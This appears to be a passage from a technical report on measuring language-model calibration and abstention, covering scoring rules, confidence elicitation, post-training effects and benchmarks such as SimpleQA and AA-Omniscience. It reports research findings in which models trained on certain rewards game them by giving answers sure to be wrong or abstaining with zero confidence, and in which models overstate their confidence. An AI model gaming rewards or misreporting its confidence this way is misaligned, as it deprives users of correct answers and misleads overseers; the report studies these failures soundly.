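Some benchmarks instead use the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages them, and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The 90/50 model's RMS error is about 0.155.

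### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score needs no bins. If $q_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The 90/50 model scores 0.25, the same score it would have got by giving 50 per cent on every question. The always-62 model gets a better score, 0.236, although only the 90/50 model's confidence contains any information about which answers are right.

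Splitting the score into three parts explains this. If $a$ is the overall accuracy and all answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each bin differs from overall accuracy, and a higher value improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how many questions the model gets right. For the 90/50 model, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is $0.024 - 0.0096 + 0.2356$. Its overconfidence worsens the score more than separating its better answers from its worse ones improves it. The always-62 model has zero reliability and zero resolution, so its score is 0.2356.

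The logarithmic score depends on the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\,\big]$$

The logarithmic score penalises extremely confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 90 to 99 per cent increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100 per cent confidence, the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer is infinite.

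Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really has of being right. Suppose that this probability is $p$ and the model reports $q$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The choice of $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.21 when it reports 70 per cent and 0.25 when it reports 90 per cent.

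A scoring rule can look sensible and still reward exaggeration. One example is a rule whose penalty is the absolute difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right, honestly reporting 70 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.42, while claiming certainty gives only 0.30.

### Discrimination

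The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, a researcher plots the share of right answers that pass a confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers that pass it, for every cutoff. If we accept only the answers the 90/50 model gives with 90 per cent confidence, we keep 68 per cent of its right answers and 47 per cent of its wrong ones.

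The area under the curve equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

The 90/50 model has 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which make 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 840 pairs and ties in 1,156. Each tie counts as half, so the area is $(840 + 578)/2{,}356$, or about 0.60. For the always-62 model, every pair is a tie and the area is 0.5, the same as chance.

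ROC area does not depend on the size of the confidences a model reports. If the 90/50 model had reported 9 and 5 per cent, its area would still be 0.60, but its calibration would be very poor. The last row of the table shows the model's scores if it reported 70 per cent instead of 90.

| Confidence given | Calibration error | Brier score | Logarithmic score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 questions, 50% on 40 | 0.12 | 0.250 | 0.736 | 0.60 |
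| 62% on all 100 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.50 |
| 70% on 60 questions, 50% on 40 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.60 |

### Token probabilities

None of these formulas specifies how to get a model's confidence, and the method researchers use can change the result as much as the choice of model.

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can show the model lettered options and read the probability it assigns to each letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this with Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) likewise found that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96 per cent, it was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for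 GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

The good results depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

Calibration is even harder to measure for free-form answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" or "It's Paris". The probability of any one wording therefore understates the model's confidence in the answer.

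Reasoning creates the opposite problem, because a model that works through a question in writing has usually settled on an answer before the final tokens, which merely repeat it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The average probability of the answer tokens was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. It still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an ROC area of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods compared on that test.

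### Asking the model

Another approach is to have the model judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer, then showed it to the model with the question and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability of the "true" option P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 per cent. It improved with 20 examples in the prompt, and for short answers it also improved when the model could compare the answer with several others it had generated.

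Models tend to rate their own answers too highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared confidence in the same answer when it was placed in the model's previous turn and when it was placed in the user's message. Across six open models, average P(True) was 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error by about 0.10 without retraining.

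P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Asking for a percentage works with any chatbot, so many benchmarks do that. But the percentage is generated text, and a model can produce "95%" because that is how confident answers usually look. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the chat versions of their six models about every option of each MMLU question, one option at a time. The average calibration error was 0.29 for P(True), 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.50 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". The test is demanding because three of the four options are wrong. A model that endorsed every option with certainty would have an error of 0.75, which is not far above the 0.61 for stated percentages.

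Tian and colleagues had found in 2023 that chat models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities. The conflict is probably due in part to the different models and prompts, and it is a good reason not to treat any one method as the model's real confidence.

### Agreement among answers

Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Nakkiran and colleagues generated several answers to each question at a temperature of 1, used another model to reduce each to a short form, and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If seven answers out of ten mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the model's answer is Paris with 70 per cent confidence.

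Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the sizes of all the groups. If group $k$ has a share $s_k$ of the answers, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread across different meanings. If ten answers split seven to three by meaning, the entropy is 0.61. If they split seven, one, one and one, it is 0.94, although the most common meaning has 70 per cent of the answers in both cases. Researchers can directly measure how well entropy discriminates between right and wrong answers, but they have to convert it to a probability of being right before they can measure calibration.

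Both methods fail when a model repeats the same mistake. If all ten answers name the wrong city, the confidence is 100 per cent and the entropy is zero. Both methods also take ten times as much computation as a single answer. Lowering the temperature makes the answers agree more without adding any knowledge.

Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless found that pretrained models of up to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. They attribute this to pretraining. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 per cent in cases where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Shifting some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text, and training should make such an easy improvement. But the model can adjust in this way only if it can predict, before writing anything, how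 likely it is to give each answer. That is feasible when the question asks for a capital city, but much less so when the model must first work through a problem. As this account predicts, the same pretrained models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step. The researchers support some steps of the full argument with weaker proofs and experiments, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

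### Probes and trained predictors

A probe estimates a model's confidence from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, rather than from its words. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and train a simple formula to predict from them whether each answer is right. They then use the formula's prediction on a new question as the model's confidence in its answer.

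A probe can become well calibrated just by learning how often the model is right overall. The probe that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.10 there but an ROC area of only 0.55, so it was close to the always-62 model. On six other question sets, its calibration error rose to 0.38.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a more elaborate predictor, adjusting the whole model along with an extra output. They called its estimate P(IK), for "I know", because it comes before the model gives any answer. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". The predictor was good at distinguishing trivia questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86.

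After training on trivia alone, the model also ranked arithmetic problems well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but its Brier score on them was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other subjects to the training cut that score to 0.042. The improvement came mostly from better calibration, since the ranking was already good. On a task of finishing story passages, the model ranked poorly until training included that task. The area was 0.61 before and 0.85 after.

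Correcting P(True) with labelled examples has the same problem. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure subjects. Of the answers with a corrected confidence above 75 per cent, fewer than 75 per cent were right.

### What post-training does to confidence

The graphs described earlier, which show that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse, come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report doesn't explain the change. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen similar miscalibration in models trained on human ratings, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. On a question with two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 90 per cent to about 71 per cent and leaves 50 per cent unchanged. It would remove almost all of the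 90/50 model's calibration error without changing its ROC area.

In newer experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran post-trained models with and without the chat format to test whether it worsens calibration. On MMLU, average calibration error was 0.06 in the pretrained models, 0.19 in the post-trained models without the chat format, and 0.22 with it. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the post-training itself.

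Moon compared successive stages of post-training in four openly documented families of models. When models that had learned from example answers were then trained on preferences between pairs of answers, their average overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy and discrimination barely changed. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the increase in overconfidence. This suggests that preference training mainly exaggerated the probabilities and left the information in them intact.

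Training models to reason can have a worse effect. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. The first imitated correct solutions by a larger model. The second wrote its own solutions and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each token, a method called distillation. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

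Li and colleagues measured how concentrated the token probabilities were at different points in a solution. At the first token, before the model had written anything, the area under the ROC curve for predicting success averaged 0.64 after distillation, 0.53 after imitation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. A figure below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on problems the model went on to fail. The first token is only a crude guide, however, and confidence over the whole solution ranked the models differently. When the researchers sampled many solutions and took a vote among only the most confident tenth instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent for the reinforcement learning model. It fell from 59.8 to 54.4 per cent for the imitation model and from 58.5 to 53.5 per cent for the distilled one.

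In the later parts of the distilled model's solutions, wrong attempts had higher confidence than right ones. Lowering every confidence score would not fix this, because the scores are in the wrong order. The paper calls these results "calibration", but in this report's terms they concern discrimination. They also come from one small model and one subject, so the ranking of the three methods may not hold for other models or subjects.

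### Training models to report calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards right answers and ignores confidence. Damani and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way on HotpotQA was right 63 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37 and a ROC area of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same calibration error and ROC area if it claimed 100 per cent confidence in every answer.

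They changed the reward to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q$, its expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. That maximum is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the reward encourages both honesty and accuracy. In the experiment, calibration error fell to 0.03 and ROC area rose to 0.69, while accuracy fell by less than a point. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, calibration error was higher, at 0.21, but the model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.46.

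The reward for being right is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0 per cent confidence. If it instead gives an answer with probability $p$ of being right and reports that probability, its expected penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 when $p$ is 70 per cent. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that this happens in practice. A small model trained for correctness solved 95 per cent of the easy problems in one mathematics set, but only 0.03 per cent when trained on the Brier penalty alone.

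The weight of the penalty also matters. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest report is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when the model's chance of being right is below 50 per cent. On those questions, the model gets a higher reward by giving up. Tan and colleagues trained a model with this reward on a version of HotpotQA, and its accuracy fell from 63 to 53 per cent on the easy questions and from 21 to 10 per cent on the hard ones. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

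Even a harmless training objective can produce an uninformative model. Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to state corrected estimates of their chance of being right. Two of them gave an estimate of 29 per cent for about 99 per cent of the answers. Their Brier scores improved because the original model had stated near certainty almost every time, but their estimates, like the always-62 model's, were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

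*CALIBER* (2026) uses separate rewards for confidence before and after reasoning. The estimate before reasoning should match the share of several attempts that succeed, and the estimate afterwards should match the result of that particular attempt. The distinction is useful because a model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem may find a solution it can check, and then have good reason to be nearly certain.

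### Results on a very hard exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark in which models answer difficult academic questions and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. It reports the RMS calibration error, and in its first results every model tested was poorly calibrated. Later that year, Kalai and colleagues noted that most models had errors above 70 per cent.

Scores have since improved, partly because researchers corrected faulty questions in the exam. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 40 per cent of the original questions correctly, with a calibration error of 56 per cent. After the corrections, it answered 48 per cent correctly, with a calibration error of 49 per cent. On the corrected questions alone, accuracy rose by 30 points and calibration error fell by 29, so much of the apparent overconfidence on those questions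 was due to errors in the exam.

An error of 49 per cent is still very large. A model with Gemini's accuracy and 96 per cent confidence on every question would have had calibration errors of about 56 per cent on the original exam and 48 per cent on the corrected one. The published figures therefore cannot show whether Gemini's confidence was higher on the questions it got right, which would require a measure of discrimination.

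The exam's creators describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that either can occur without the other. A model that gave every answer with 0 per cent confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and an error of 100 per cent if they were all correct.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Calibration error depends on how researchers choose the bins. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 42 right, and gives 40 answers with 50 per cent confidence and gets 32 right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the model is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and its calibration error is 0.24. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 74 per cent, so the error is zero.

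Very small bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 50 per cent confidence, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.06 in bins of 40 answers and 0.19 in bins of four. Papers choose their bins differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues divided the range of confidence into ten equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in ten bins. *AssertBench* (2025) uses bins of 50 answers, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge their own proofs in theoretical computer science, uses bins of 40.

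The difficulty of the questions can affect a model's measured calibration error more than how its answers are binned. A model that always reports 90 per cent confidence has no calibration error on an exam where it gets nine answers in ten right, and an error of 0.50 where it gets four in ten right. This is an extreme case of the hard–easy effect found in people. Very hard tests can instead make Brier scores look too good. A model that is right 2 per cent of the time and always reports 2 per cent confidence scores about 0.02, where 0 is perfect, even though it reports the same confidence for every answer. Kadavath and colleagues warn that their own Brier scores on difficult mathematics problems are misleading for this reason.

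Calibration error also changes if a model may decline to answer. If the 90/50 model skipped its 40 doubtful questions, its calibration error would rise from 0.12 to 0.20, even though it would make fewer mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) computed calibration only on the questions that models chose to answer without qualification. Across 14 models, better calibration on those questions was not reliably associated with more restraint, but 14 models are too few to rule out a connection.

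Long answers raise a more basic problem, because it is unclear what a single percentage would refer to. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12 per cent. A model could honestly report either number, and a reader who mistook one for the other would be badly misled. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that addresses this by attaching a confidence to each sentence and rewarding it with the logarithmic score. But a sentence can contain several claims, and claims are often not independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong.

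## How abstention is scored

A model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right must still either answer or abstain. The better choice depends on how a wrong answer is scored compared with an abstention, and most benchmarks score them the same.

### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts $L$ points for an error. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

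$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The correctness threshold is the chance of being right above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer give thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the penalty is 1, and loses 0.6 when it is 3.

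Other scales produce the same threshold $t$. Kalai and colleagues prefer to give errors no credit and abstentions partial credit of $t$, because when $t = 0.75$, "abstaining earns 75 per cent credit" is easier to understand than a penalty of 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives $1-t$ for a correct answer and deducts $t$ for an error, so the expected gain from answering is $p-t$.

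Plain accuracy scores errors and abstentions as zero. $L$ and the threshold are therefore both 0, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, as Ravikumar points out, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and an abstention earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even so, WildBench's ten-point scale may give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 it may give a fair answer containing hallucinations.

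### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Hendrycks and colleagues used in their definition of AGI, records abstentions separately. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the set. Human trainers wrote 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. For each question, a second trainer had to reach the same answer independently, and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models had to be wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty.

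Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on this test and got the percentages in the first three columns below. The other columns show the results of applying the formula to those percentages, per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
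| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than the other model's, but the other model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. At a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would score higher than either.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini answered 21.8 per cent correctly and o4-mini 20.2 per cent, so the apparent difference in knowledge had come from GPT-5-mini's caution. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones. About 9 per cent of the added answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of its earlier answers, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

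Wei and colleagues also report the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. That figure is easy to inflate, since a model could answer one question it was sure of and score 100 per cent. They therefore combine it with overall accuracy in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. If a model answers $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, the F-score is

$$F = \frac{2C}{N+A}$$

One more answer, with probability $p$ of being right, adds $2p$ on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score whenever $p$ is greater than $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40 per cent gains from any guess with more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score encourages guessing, and suggest a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. At a penalty of 9, none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero.

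### Risk and coverage

A single penalty tests a model at one threshold. Researchers cover the full range of thresholds by measuring coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. They rank the answers by confidence, accept the most confident first, and plot how selective risk changes as coverage grows.

The 90/50 model from the calibration examples got 42 of its 60 more confident answers right. Accepting only those 60 gives a coverage of 60 per cent and a risk of 30 per cent, while accepting all 100 raises the risk to 38 per cent. The always-62 model has a risk of about 38 per cent at any coverage. The shape of the curve therefore depends on discrimination, not calibration.

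C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems established the best point on the curve to stop: the system should answer when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for an error, and abstain otherwise. Following this rule requires calibration. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the 90/50 model would answer the 60 questions on which its confidence is 90 per cent, and with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer it would score $42 - 3 \times 18 = -12$. If its confidence on those questions had matched its actual accuracy of 70 per cent, it would have abstained and scored zero.

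A better way of judging answers can improve both coverage and risk. Terven and colleagues trained an adapted copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, to predict which of the model's answers were right. They compared this selector with the original model's calibrated P(True), its estimate of the probability that its answer was true. On a set of trivia questions, with results combined over thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent, coverage was 20.2 per cent with P(True) and 30.9 per cent with the selector, while risk fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On a second set of questions, not used in training, the selector did better than P(True) but still scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

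An operator who knows what risk is acceptable can also use it to choose a confidence cutoff. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose the cutoff that accepts the most answers while keeping a cautious upper estimate of the risk below a set level. This estimate is further above the observed risk when the sample is small. If a cutoff chosen in advance accepts 200 test answers and 10 are wrong, the observed risk is 5 per cent, but the simpler of their two formulas guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the true risk is below about 14 per cent. With 100 errors in 2,000 answers, the limit falls to about 8 per cent. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the test questions. The selector's failure on unfamiliar questions illustrates what can happen when they do not.

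### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model cannot apply Chow's rule if nobody tells it the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which the prompt states how the test scores errors and abstentions. They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt contained only the question in the ordinary condition, and also stated the credit for abstaining, equivalent to an error penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9, in the open condition.

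The aim was to find out whether each kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. The method has a model answer the question twice and then judge whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Each cell in the table below shows the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, question only | Penalty 1, question only | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
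|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. The error rate, which is the first column minus the second, fell from about 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini and from about 47 to 15 per cent for Grok. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every score.

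Some of this improvement does not depend on stating the rule, since the second column shows that a penalty of 1 favours the check even when the models are not told the penalty. At a stated penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, Kalai and colleagues changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from a second attempt, not from abstention. The open rubric clearly gives models a chance to adapt. Without the check, stating the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

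Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Fewer than 75 per cent of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 per cent at a penalty of 9. With one exception, they abstained more each time the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. However, a model could also score below zero if it estimated its chances of being right well but failed to compare them with the threshold.

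### Whether models that abstain follow the threshold

Moon tested these explanations separately in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main experiment used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four families, with three post-training stages from each family, for 12 versions in total. The models answered trivia questions at several thresholds, which the prompts stated in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". If a model follows the rule and its beliefs stay the same, a higher threshold cannot make it abstain less. The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 questions.

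| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line greatly increased abstention, but the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at a threshold of 90 per cent than at 50 per cent. The models also made contradictory decisions that are not visible in the averages. A typical model declined to answer 13.5 per cent of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. For the worst model, the figure was 40 per cent.

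Four other open models had more room to increase their abstention than the model that already abstained on 93 per cent of questions. With the added line, they abstained on only 38 to 66 per cent, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

Moon also ran a test in which models didn't have to estimate their chance of being correct. Each model was shown one of its own answers with the probability that it was correct, and had to either give the answer or abstain. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth giving at a threshold of 50 per cent but not at 90. On a scale where 1 means following this rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Some models' choices depended partly on their own assessment of the answer as well as the stated probability, which makes the result a little harder to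 interpret. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold hardly affected how often they abstained when answering questions themselves.

Training only partly helped. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent. At 30 per cent, a threshold it wasn't trained on, the model answered 17 per cent of questions, fewer than the 31 per cent it answered at 50. A version trained on four thresholds answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, answering 64, 27 and 5 per cent at thresholds of 30, 50 and 75. But adding the irrelevant instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at the 75 per cent threshold from 5 to 93 per cent.

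Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. When Moon released an answer only if the model's corrected P(True) exceeded the threshold, the 12 models answered 46, 17 and 4 per cent of questions at thresholds of 50, 75 and 90, and 71, 82 and 89 per cent of those answers were correct. This method guarantees that raising the threshold never increases coverage, but it relies on a good correction. Moon's correction, as described earlier, transferred poorly to more obscure questions.

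Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, whereas the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did generally respond to the threshold. Larger models may therefore follow such instructions better, though the frontier models still had negative scores. In both cases, an abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model follows a threshold. An evaluator has to change the threshold and see which questions the model stops answering.

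### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a fixed penalty in its test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without search or other tools. Their prompt includes an instruction to say so if they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it omits the penalty.

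Another language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the true heating value of a fuel is 24.8 units, "25" is partially correct and "28" is incorrect. Writing $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the numbers of replies with each mark, the main score is

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

This amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50 per cent. Jackson and colleagues also report accuracy and a hallucination rate:

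$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so this rate can be far higher than the error rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. The model failed to answer 43 per cent of the questions correctly, and 86 per cent of 43 is 37, so it was wrong on 37 per cent of all questions. It gave a partial answer or abstained on the remaining 6 per cent. Most of its answers were therefore correct, despite the 86 per cent hallucination rate. Its index was 57 minus 37, or 20.

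The hallucination rate can also rise without any increase in wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Another gets 85 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 5. Both have an error rate of 10 per cent, but the hallucination rate is 20 per cent for the first model and 67 per cent for the second.

Because the hallucination rate counts only non-correct replies, including it in a larger score can cancel the benefit of a correct answer. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the weights in version 5.0 of the company's overall ranking, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent and the share of non-correct replies that are not hallucinations counts for 5. Suppose a model with GPT-5.5's figures turned one abstention per 100 questions into a correct answer. If the ranking adds up plain percentages, the higher accuracy would add 0.1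 points. But the hallucination rate would rise from 86 to 88 per cent, because its denominator would contain fewer questions, and that would subtract about 0.1 points.

Scores also depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

### Ignorance, unanswerable questions and refusals

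SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of questions that have answers, which the model may not know. Other questions can't be answered from the information supplied. Kalai and colleagues cite one from a test of social bias, in which a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing and the model is asked who likely planted the bomb. The correct reply, that there is no way to tell, deserves full marks, whereas admitting ignorance about a SimpleQA question deserves at most partial credit. AbstentionBench collects many other questions that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary context, like "What does PGGB stand for?" A program that always declined would get a perfect score on a set made up only of unanswerable questions, so a fair test also includes similar questions that have answers.

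A policy refusal does not show what a model knows. Ravikumar would leave such refusals to safety benchmarks, because counting them would distort measurements of ability. Graders cannot always distinguish them from other abstentions. For example, SimpleQA's "not attempted" category includes replies that tell the user to look the answer up online, whether the model did not know the answer, was being cautious or was following a rule.

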